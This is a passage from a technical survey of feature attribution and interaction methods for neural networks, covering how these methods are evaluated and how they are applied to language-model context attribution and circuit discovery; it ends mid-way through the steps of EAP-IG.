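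In the symptom example, Integrated Gradients gives fever a score of 5 without a cough and 1 with one. Fever's individual effect is therefore 5, and the cough's meta-attribution to fever is −4. The numbers are the same with fever and cough swapped, so the two meta-attributions sum to the interaction of −8.

Meta-attributions can also be asymmetric. The table returns to x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 1), where the correct main effects are 1 and 0:

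| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Effect of x₂ on the score of x₁ | Effect of x₁ on the score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 10/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2 |
| Shapley value applied twice | 5/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Meta-attributions of Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Meta-attributions of the Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Meta-attributions of gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

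The last row has the wrong total because gradient times input is not complete. Meta-attributions divide up a first-order score, so any faults in that score carry over.

The paper proves that many existing pair scores already divide up a first-order score in this way. In a complete Shapley interaction index, a feature's own score plus half of each of its pair scores equals its Shapley value. In the vault with three keys, Shapley–Taylor gives 0 + ½(1/3 + 1/3) and Faith-Shap gives −1/6 + ½(1/2 + 1/2). Both equal 1/3, although the two indices differ on every individual score. For Integrated Hessians, each row total equals the feature's Integrated Gradients score, as does the corresponding total for sum of powers.

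Another theorem shows that adding the two directions of the Shapley version gives the Shapley–Taylor pair score, and that adding the two directions of the Integrated Gradients version gives sum of powers. The new method therefore recovers both scores and also shows how each one divides between the two directions.

Its main practical advantage is that it works with any first-order method that can score altered inputs, including attention-based ones, and it needs no second derivatives. Baniecki, Fumagalli and Biecek used it to explain how CLIP and similar models match pictures with captions, by computing how much each caption word changed each image patch's score.

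The scores were tested on grids of four ImageNet photographs. Each grid's caption named one to four of the objects shown, and the test measured what share of the total interaction linked each word to the photograph of its object. Random scores would give a share of 0.25.

| Method | CLIP, one object named | CLIP, four objects | MetaCLIP-2, one object | MetaCLIP-2, four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
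| Attention | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Meta-attributions of attention | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Meta-attributions of Grad-ECLIP | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| FIxLIP (Banzhaf interactions) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| exCLIP (second-order gradients) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

A first-order method must score at chance, 0.25, because it produces one heat map for the whole caption and cannot link a patch to one of four words. This makes the improvement from 0.25 less impressive. FIxLIP and exCLIP are the fairer comparison because they also score pairs. Meta-attributions of attention did better than both on CLIP and tied with exCLIP on MetaCLIP-2 with four objects, in much less computing time.

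There is less evidence for language models. The paper applies the method to Gemma 3 on a small set of prompts in which people had marked the interactions, and calls this a qualitative showcase. The theory also assumes that absent features take fixed reference values, so the usual difficulties of choosing them remain.

### SmoothHess

Replacing every ReLU with softplus smooths each unit separately, and the combined effect in a deep network is hard to predict. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) smooths the network's output instead. It averages f over Gaussian noise around the input and takes the Hessian of this averaged function.

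Averaging the network's own second derivatives over the noise would not work, because they are all 0. However, an extension of a result in statistics called Stein's lemma expresses the Hessian of the average using gradients alone. If δ is the noise added to the input and σ is its standard deviation, the entry for features i and j is the average of

δᵢ × ∂f(x + δ)/∂xⱼ / σ²

This measures whether the slope for feature j tends to rise or fall when the noise raises feature i. In the symptom example, raising the fever by δ lowers the slope for cough by 8δ, so the score is the average of −8δ²/σ², which is −8 for any amount of noise. For a single ReLU at its kink, the slope is 1 if δ is positive and 0 otherwise. The average is about 0.4/σ, so the kink has a finite curvature that depends on the amount of noise.

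Torop and colleagues compared the two kinds of smoothing on a toy function that equals Kx₁x₂, with K set to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. At the origin, a method that treats all directions equally should give the average of the four K values, 2.5. SmoothHess did so at nearly every noise level, while the softplus Hessian did so for almost no value of β.

Torop and colleagues then tested how well a quadratic function built from the gradient and Hessian predicts a network's output near an input. The tests covered three image datasets, two kinds of output and three distances, and SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations. For the class score of a ResNet-18 network on the CIFAR10 photographs, the mean squared error at the smallest distance was 0.00098 for SmoothHess and 0.0021 for softplus. Tuning does not explain the difference, because they tried more than 100 values of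 β for softplus and only three noise levels for SmoothHess.

SmoothHess measures interactions more locally than Integrated Hessians. It uses no reference input, and its entries do not add up to a difference between two predictions. In the XOR network, it would detect no interaction at (1, 1) if the noise were too weak to leave the surrounding flat region. Storing the full table is also impractical for large images, since an ImageNet photograph has about 10¹⁰ pairs of input values.

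### H-Sets

H-Sets, the method of Mehrotra and colleagues for finding groups of interacting pixels, deals with this size problem by computing only a few rows of the Hessian. It builds each group in several steps:

1. Divide the image into regions with Segment Anything, a general segmentation model.
2. Start from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a region.
3. Compute the second derivatives that pair this pixel with all the others, and add every pixel whose value exceeds 0.5.
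4. Repeat from the strongest new pixel until the group has 2,000 members, or 3,000 for the bird photographs in the CUB dataset.

The method forms five such groups per image. To score each group, it integrates the slope in the group's direction along a path from a black image, and combines the results for random subsets of the group. It does not use the Hessian, because second derivatives vanish where the network is saturated. Mehrotra and colleagues tried softplus as a smooth replacement for ReLU but found the resulting interactions noisy, so they use a different one.

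The design excludes negative interactions, so a pair like fever and cough, with a second derivative of −8, would never pass the threshold. The scores also use absolute values, so they cannot show whether a group raised or lowered the output. The paper lists both non-negative scores and linearity among the method's properties, but these conflict because, under linearity, multiplying a model by −1 would have to make every score negative.

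Mehrotra and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the highest-scored pixels and recording how far performance fell. H-Sets did best of the six methods in the main comparison, for all four networks on both datasets. On ImageNet with the VGG network, it scored 0.34 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.13. But DeepLIFT, reported in the supplement, scored higher than H-Sets on both VGG (0.43 vs. 0.34) and DenseNet (0.43 vs. 0.38). DeepLIFT scores pixels individually and needs only one backward pass.

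H-Sets is also slow. It took between 16 and 46 seconds per image, while Integrated Gradients took less than 0.3 seconds.

It is unclear how much the Hessian contributes. On MobileNet, faithfulness stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold on the second derivatives varied from 0.1 to 0.8. Mehrotra and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the strength of the interactions matters little. Starting from random pixels instead of those chosen by Integrated Gradients did more harm, lowering the score from 0.65 to 0.50 on the bird photographs with VGG. Growing the groups by distance between pixels, without second derivatives, would directly test the Hessian's contribution.

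### When the Hessian changes little

The same experiments included CAFO and CASO, the two methods of Singla and colleagues that score single pixels by approximating the loss. Only CASO uses the Hessian in its approximation. The two methods had the same average faithfulness to two decimal places in all eight settings, but CAFO took less than 0.2 seconds per image and CASO took between 1.3 and 16 seconds.

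This agrees with the theorem Singla and colleagues proved in 2019, that the Hessian hardly changes the pixel scores when there are many classes and the network gives one of them a probability close to 1. Near a given input, a ReLU network's class scores are linear, so the loss curves only because the network converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. With 1,000 classes, the loss then curves about 1,000 times as strongly when the predicted class's score falls relative to all the others together as when the other scores change only relative to one another. The gradient already points in the direction in which the loss curves most, so the Hessian mostly repeats the information in the gradient.

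The theorem concerns the loss and the scores of single pixels, and does not imply that interactions are weak. When Torop and colleagues approximated class scores and internal neurons instead of the loss, adding the Hessian to the smoothed gradient reduced the error by a factor of about 4 to 16.

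## How attribution methods are tested

No one knows the correct attributions for a trained deep network, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. For example, they check whether removing the highest-scored features changes the output, or whether the highest scores fall on the object a classifier recognises. Each test assumes something about how a correct attribution would behave, and a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

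### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They instead compared the top-ranked features, their order and their signs.

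The study turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose one method explains a loan decision by scoring salary 5, debt −3 and age 1, while another scores them 3, 4 and 1. The first four measures below use each method's top two features by absolute score, and the last two use all three.

| Measure | What it compares | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both methods name | 1 |
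| Rank agreement | Share that both name in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both name with the same sign | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the rankings | 1/2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They tested the methods on records of 4,937 criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset, with seven features each, and 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features each, as well as on news sentences and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the attribution scores stabilized, so sampling noise should explain little of the disagreement between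 methods.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. This is expected from the methods' definitions. The saver's gradient of (1.05, 10) ranks the second investment first, while the contributions of 1,050 and 100 dollars rank the first investment first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in each investment and the contributions measure how much each investment added to the total.

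The methods disagreed more on text. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they said which one they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. Their main reasons were that a method had better theory or was newer (33%), that an explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal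 rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring a property such as faithfulness.

Choosing between conflicting explanations by intuition is risky because it favours those that make a flawed model look sensible. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This gives users fewer conflicts to resolve, but it changes the model, and two methods that agree can both be wrong. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices such as the reference input and the value function, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

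### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test, also called pixel flipping for images, removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each removal. A good ranking should make the output fall early, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. An insertion test starts with no features and adds them in the same order, so a larger area is better.

The two tests can contradict each other when features are redundant. Suppose a film review gets 1 point if it contains "great", "superb" or both, and another 0.3 points if it contains "funny". For a review with all three words:

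| Order | Output during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Output during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great, superb, funny | 1.3, 1.3, 0.3, 0 | 2.25 | 0, 1, 1, 1.3 | 2.65 |
| great, funny, superb | 1.3, 1.3, 1, 0 | 2.95 | 0, 1, 1.3, 1.3 | 2.95 |
| funny, great, superb | 1.3, 1, 1, 0 | 2.65 | 0, 0.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 2.25 |

The best order for insertion is the worst for deletion. The result also depends on how many words the test removes. The Shapley values are 0.5 for "great" and "superb" and 0.3 for "funny", and removing the words in that order gives the best full deletion curve. But if the test stops after one removal, deleting "funny" first looks best. Occlusion would then win, although it gives the other two words a score of 0.

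Deletion tests also ignore the size of the scores, and sometimes their sign. In the symptom example, removing the symptoms one at a time changes the output from 2 to 5 and then to 0, whichever symptom is removed first. Scores of 1 and 1 therefore produce the same curve as −3 and −3. The test also needs a replacement for removed features, and the choice favours methods that use the same replacement. The altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data.

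In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used tests of this kind on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. They trained three networks for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For about 1,000 samples per task, they measured comprehensiveness (the drop in predicted probability after removing the features a method marks as relevant) and sufficiency (the drop after removing those it marks as irrelevant). A good method has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so they multiplied comprehensiveness by 1 minus sufficiency.

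| Method | Beat LIME | Beat KernelSHAP | Beat random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 7 of 9 | | 9 of 9 |
| LIME | | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

A method that weights attention by its gradients beat Integrated Gradients in four cases among the six networks with attention layers, and was about 15 times faster. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME, and they advise against both for such models.

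LIME may have done poorly partly because it used only 200 samples per explanation. Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 for tabular data with only seven features, and S-LIME sometimes needed far more for its sepsis network. The win counts don't show how large the differences were.

### Remove-and-retrain

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain in 2018 to deal with the unnatural inputs created by blanking out pixels. Because the network is retrained on images with blanked-out pixels, any loss of accuracy should come from missing information. On several image datasets, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

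This result is weaker evidence against the attribution methods than it appears, because the test measures how much information is lost when the features are removed. In the earlier example of f = x₁, where x₂ always equals x₁, a new network trained without x₁ can use x₂ instead and lose no accuracy. An attribution that correctly gives x₁ all the credit therefore looks worthless. This problem is common in images because neighbouring pixels often contain nearly the same information.

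In 2022, Yao Rong and colleagues pointed out another flaw, that the shape of the blanked-out area can reveal the class, so a retrained network may classify a bird from a bird-shaped hole. Their alternative fills each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the shape harder to detect. It also avoids retraining, which takes a lot of computation and is impossible for anyone who can only query a finished model.

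### Randomizing the weights

An attribution should depend on what the model has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and comparing the attributions before and after. Plain gradients changed, but guided backpropagation hardly changed when they randomized the upper layers. They also noted that some attribution maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

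*Playing the network backward* repeated the test in 2026. The table shows how similar the maps remained when nearly all the weights were random. Rank correlation compares how the two maps rank the pixels by absolute score, and edge correlation compares their patterns of edges.

| Method | VGG-16, rank | VGG-16, edges | ViT-B/16, rank | ViT-B/16, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
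| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

LIME and KernelSHAP have high edge correlations because they take their segments from the image, so the segment borders don't depend on the model. On a third network, ResNet-50, randomization made the output independent of the segments, and both methods correctly gave uniform maps.

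Integrated Gradients keeps some structure because, with a black reference, dark pixels tend to get small scores whatever the weights are. Methods that measure contributions relative to a reference will therefore always give somewhat similar scores under different weights, and this similarity does not show that they ignore the weights.

In a related criticism, Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that similarity can stay deceptively high because some of the input's structure survives randomization from the output downwards. *Playing the network backward* found that its own method's routes through the network changed almost completely while the final map stayed fairly similar. The paper accepts that such a map is still a poor guide for debugging, since users see only the map, not the routes.

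Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method explains the model. Random numbers generated from the model's weights would explain nothing, but they would pass because they would change completely with every new set of weights.

### Planted answers

Researchers can also build the data or the model so that they know which features matter. LIME's word-recovery experiment and the simulated feature pairs for Integrated Hessians are examples. The main risk is that a network may not learn what the researchers planted. A feature can also affect the output without carrying information about the class, as carbohydrates do in the diabetes example.

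*Feature salience* used a translucent watermark to test whether attributions reveal a shortcut. The researchers made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They trained 25 networks on each version. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a network gives a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat.

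| Watermark during training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Never | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group of networks relied on the watermark, because they did much worse when it no longer indicated a dog. An attribution method that reveals shortcuts should therefore score the watermark much higher for these networks than for the second group.

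Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and three other methods barely distinguished the first group of networks from the second. In all three groups, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average absolute score when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. For Integrated Gradients, the presence of the watermark explained 64% of the variation in the ratio of the area's score to the average across all the networks. Whether a network came from the first or the second group explained only 2%. The ratio was highest for networks trained without watermarks.

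These high scores may be correct, because the watermark lowered the performance of the networks that had never seen it and so did affect their outputs. The second group may also have used it to correct the pixels underneath. But a user who saw the watermark highlighted on the map could not have told whether the network was using it as a shortcut. An earlier study had reported that layer-wise relevance propagation exposed a photographer's watermark as a shortcut for recognising horses. *Feature salience* suggests that the method would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not used it as a shortcut.

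Much of the effect probably comes from the reference input, since a reference of zeros gives more attribution to bright pixels and the watermark made pixels brighter. When the researchers reversed the coding so that 0 meant white, the picture looked the same and the networks trained on the reversed coding performed about equally well, but the watermark's share fell below average for GradientSHAP. It also fell for Integrated Gradients in the first two groups.

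A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods, including Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, assigned more attribution to the lightness channel in brighter pictures, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training. The study did not test LIME or KernelSHAP.

### Locating objects

Localization tests compare attributions with outlines of the object in a photograph. One measure is the share of the total attribution that falls on the object. In the pointing game, an attribution passes if its highest-scored pixel falls on the object. Both measures are valid only if the network relies on the object itself. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful attribution would highlight the background and fail both tests.

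*Playing the network backward* compared methods on 565 ImageNet photographs. The first two rows of the table measure localization, and higher is better. In the other rows, lower is better. They measure the network's output as the first 20% of pixels are removed, its output as patches of 39 by 39 pixels are removed, and the largest relative change in the scores over 50 noisy copies of an image.

| Measure | ViT-B/16: Integrated Gradients | ViT-B/16: LIME | ViT-B/16: KernelSHAP | VGG-16: Integrated Gradients | VGG-16: LIME | VGG-16: KernelSHAP |
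|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share on the object | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Pointing game | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Removing pixels | 7.93 | 7.68 | 7.50 | 11.89 | 12.62 | 12.82 |
| Removing patches | 5.71 | 5.38 | 5.14 | 6.44 | 5.79 | 6.14 |
| Change under noise | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

LIME's large lead in the pointing game is partly an artefact of how ties are scored. LIME and KernelSHAP divided each image into about 80 segments and gave every pixel in a segment the same score. The test counts a hit if any of the tied top pixels falls on the object, so a top segment that is mostly background can still count as a hit. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from KernelSHAP's top segment on ViT-B/16, its hit rate fell from 0.96 to below the 0.86 of their own method. LIME's lead over Integrated Gradients is much smaller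 when the measure is the share of attribution that falls on the object.

On both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients did better than LIME when the test removed single pixels, but worse when it removed patches. This is probably because Integrated Gradients scores single pixels and LIME scores whole segments, so each does well when the test removes pieces about the size of those it scores.

LIME and KernelSHAP ran at one fixed setting each, while the researchers chose the number of steps for Integrated Gradients on 50 separate images.

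### Stability

A stability test repeats an explanation after a change that should not matter, such as a new random seed or slight noise in the input. Low stability is a warning, but high stability proves little, since a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable. Changing the input can also change the model's output, and then the attribution should change too.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how rounding a feature affects KernelSHAP and LIME explanations. The model was a random forest that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without retraining the model, Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin and compared the explanations for 120 people before and after. The tests used three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people.

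Patel measured the sampling noise by rerunning each method on the original data with different seeds. The age score, as a share of the total attribution, varied about five times as much for LIME as for KernelSHAP. The table shows the change caused by rounding, divided by this noise.

| Bins | KernelSHAP, change ÷ noise | LIME, change ÷ noise | Predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
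| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

Rounding moved KernelSHAP's age score by more than the noise in all six cases, but LIME's in only two. A ratio below 1 means that someone comparing two separate runs of LIME could not tell the effect of rounding from noise. It does not mean that rounding had no effect, because the explanations before and after rounding used the same random samples.

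KernelSHAP's age score changed a lot for between 45% and 94% of people without their predicted class changing, so checking that predictions stay the same does not show that explanations do. The order of the features hardly changed, though. The median rank correlation was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the top three features usually stayed the same.

KernelSHAP's larger response is not necessarily a fault. Patel proves that rounding inside the model gives KernelSHAP the same scores as rounding the person's age and the ages in the comparison data. With three bins containing equal numbers of people, everyone in the oldest bin, from 44 to 90, is treated as 67, so a 45-year-old's age score should change. KernelSHAP's scores must also add up to the difference in output, while LIME's intercept can absorb a change. The study covers one random forest and one rounded feature, so the ratios may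 not carry over to deep networks.

### Rankings that hold across tests

Methods that use a network's internal structure did best on removal tests in both 2026 comparisons that included them. On all three image networks, the network's output was lowest when pixels and patches were removed according to versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. In the clinical study, gradient-weighted attention beat both LIME and KernelSHAP in five of six cases each. But DeepLIFT, which also works layer by layer, did worse than random scores in three of nine clinical cases.

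Even the first result does not extend to the randomization test. On VGG-16, one of the versions of layer-wise relevance propagation that did well on pixel removal kept a rank correlation of 0.34 after randomization, the highest of any method. The plain gradient showed the opposite pattern on ViT-B/16, with almost no correlation after randomization but the worst result on pixel removal.

KernelSHAP usually did better than LIME. It did better in seven of nine clinical comparisons, varied less between runs on the census data, and scored better on every measure in the table for ViT-B/16. However, LIME scored better on all of those measures for VGG-16. KernelSHAP used about twice as many samples in the image comparison, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

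The ranking of Integrated Gradients and LIME varied between tests. Integrated Gradients did better in all nine clinical comparisons, while LIME located objects better and changed less under noise on all three image networks. Someone choosing between them should use a test that resembles the intended use and removes features of the same size as those the user will see.

### Whether explanations help people

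Researchers can also test how an explanation affects the people who read it. In a simulation test, people predict the model's output for new inputs, with and without explanations. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation this way, on text and tabular data. LIME helped people predict the model's output on tabular data, but there was no clear evidence that it helped on text. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

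Additive scores are not designed to predict a model's output when features change. For example, KernelSHAP's scores give the wrong output for a patient with only one symptom. The impossibility theorem shows a similar limit on predicting the effect of changing a feature.

Other experiments test whether explanations help people make better decisions. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI system's advice on the sentiment of reviews and on questions from a law school admission test. Some participants also saw explanations, including words highlighted by LIME for the reviews. The explanations did not improve the accuracy of final decisions more than showing the system's confidence did, but they made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

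Explanations can also distract people from errors. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave people apartment price estimates from linear models. People who could see the workings of a model with only two features predicted its output better, but seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes. The study tested transparent models, not attributions for a deep network, but attributions present similar information.

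A 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, cited by Krishna and colleagues, found that even data scientists did not understand interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models. In the original LIME experiments, explanations helped people choose between classifiers and notice that a classifier relied on snow. Those classifiers used features that people could easily recognise as irrelevant, which made the task easier than finding an unknown fault. The four comparisons from 2026 measured only the attributions and had no human participants.

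## Use as comparison baselines on language models and internal features

To use Integrated Gradients or SHAP as a comparison baseline on a language model, we first have to choose the output to explain, the features and a way to remove them. An image classifier has a fixed set of pixels and, once we pick a class, a single output. At each step, a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word). It then converts the logits into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

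### Outputs, units and costs

The simplest output to explain is the logit or probability of one token. To study a choice between two tokens, such as "is" and "are", researchers usually take the difference between their logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For a whole answer, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. They keep the answer fixed and recompute its probability for every altered prompt, because sampling again could produce a different answer. The answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can be found by adding the scores for each answer token's log-probability, but probabilities can't be handled this way because they multiply.

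Integrated Gradients scores every number in a token's embedding, and adding these scores gives the score of a token, a sentence or a document. Shapley values, however, depend on how the input is divided into units. In the three-key vault, two keys have a total Shapley value of 2/3 if they are separate but only 1/2 if they are on one ring and count as a single unit. Integrated Gradients gives them 2/3 either way.

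Larger units also reduce the cost of methods that remove features. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens scored one at a time:

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients, 500 steps | 500 forward, 500 backward |
| Removing one token at a time | about 1,000 forward |
| KernelSHAP without a penalty | at least about 1,000 forward |
| Permutation sampling, 10 orders | about 10,000 forward |

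Scoring 40 sentences instead of 1,000 tokens reduces the number of runs in the third row to about 40. Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models mostly an open problem, because answers vary with sampling, gradients take a lot of compute for very large models, and the right unit to score may be anything from part of a word to a whole document.

### Attributing an answer to its context

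People often give a language model documents and ask a question about them. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapted LIME to find which passages led to the answer. These can differ from the passages that support it. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence should get a high score even though it doesn't support the answer. A supporting sentence may get a low score if the model had already learned the fact in training.

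ContextCite works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Delete each sentence with probability 1/2, and repeat this to get at least 32 altered contexts.
3. For each altered context, compute the probability of the original answer and convert it to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better than probabilities do.
4. Fit a linear model with Lasso. Its coefficients are the scores.

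This is LIME with equal weights, the setting that gave each symptom a score of 1. The surrogate therefore approximates the model over all possible deletions, not only those that leave the context nearly full.

The method can work with 32 runs because few sentences matter for any one statement. In one example with a 98-sentence context, two sentences explained nearly all the variation. According to a known result on Lasso, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. The same runs are reused for every statement in the answer.

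Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They deleted the highest-scored sentences and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability. They also checked whether the summed scores of the remaining sentences predicted the effect of random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat deleting one sentence at a time, attention weights, gradient size and similarity of meaning. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. The gradient baseline used the size of the plain gradient, so the result is little evidence about Integrated Gradients.

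They also compared their equally weighted regression with one that used KernelSHAP's weights, keeping Lasso in both. The equally weighted version found sentences with a larger effect, especially with few runs. But the test rewards large drops after deletion, while the Shapley value is meant to divide the whole difference between the full and the empty context.

When an attacker had hidden instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them first in more than 95% of cases. Giving the model only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest improved its answers on both datasets tested.

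The surrogate scores sentences too low when they repeat the same fact. Suppose the log-odds of an answer rise by 1 if at least one of five sentences is present. Each sentence then matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in 1/16 of the altered contexts, so its score is 1/16 before the Lasso penalty shrinks it further. The Shapley value is 1/5, and deleting one sentence at a time gives 0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to hold some altered contexts out of the fit and check the surrogate's predictions on them.

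Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John. The surrogate predicted the effects of random deletions less well when the features were single words than when they were sentences, perhaps because words depend more on one another.

*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up one-at-a-time deletion of sources, for example by using a smaller model as a stand-in. It uses ContextCite as a comparison baseline and describes it as an approximation to one-at-a-time deletion. This description is inaccurate, because for the five sentences the two methods give 1/16 and 0 even with unlimited runs. A test of how closely ContextCite reproduces one-at-a-time scores would count this difference as an error.

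A successor, AT2, avoids fitting a new surrogate for every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each attention head one coefficient and score a passage by the weighted sum of the attention it receives from the answer. They learn the coefficients from 2,000 examples with 32 altered inputs each, which takes 64,000 forward runs. Scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one forward run. After about 2,000 answers, AT2 has used less total compute, including training, than a surrogate that needs 32 runs per answer.

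On most tests, AT2 was about as accurate as separate surrogates that used many runs, and training it on general instructions worked nearly as well as training it on the task itself. It can also attribute a final answer to the reasoning text that a model wrote beforehand. Both training and evaluation used the effects of deleting text, so the results show that AT2 can predict those effects with little compute, but not that deletion is the right test.

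### Edge attribution patching with Integrated Gradients

Attribution methods can also score activations inside a network. The later layers are a function of the activations at a given layer, so Integrated Gradients can score each activation by comparing that layer's activations with their values for a reference input. The same calculation works for neurons, features learned by a second network, and connections between components.

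In a transformer, each component reads the sum of the outputs of earlier components. An edge is the contribution of one component, u, to the input of a later one, v. Researchers look for a circuit, a small set of edges that is enough to perform a task. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model still used for this research, has 32,491 edges.

Activation patching measures the importance of an edge directly. The model runs on a clean input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", but one edge is given its value from a corrupted input, such as "The key on the cabinet". The edge's importance is how much this changes the model's preference for "are" over "is". Testing every edge takes 32,491 runs per pair of inputs.

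Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward run. It multiplies the difference between the two values of an edge by the gradient at the clean input, so it is gradient times input with a reference. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were on average about twice as large.

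Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single gradient with an average. Their method, EAP-IG, has these steps:

1. Choose pairs of clean and corrupted inputs, and a loss L that rises as the model loses the behaviour in question.
2. Run the model on both inputs and record the output of every component u, written aᵤ for the clean input and a'ᵤ for the corrupted one.
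3. Blend the embeddings of the two inputs at m points on the line from corrupted to clean. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5.
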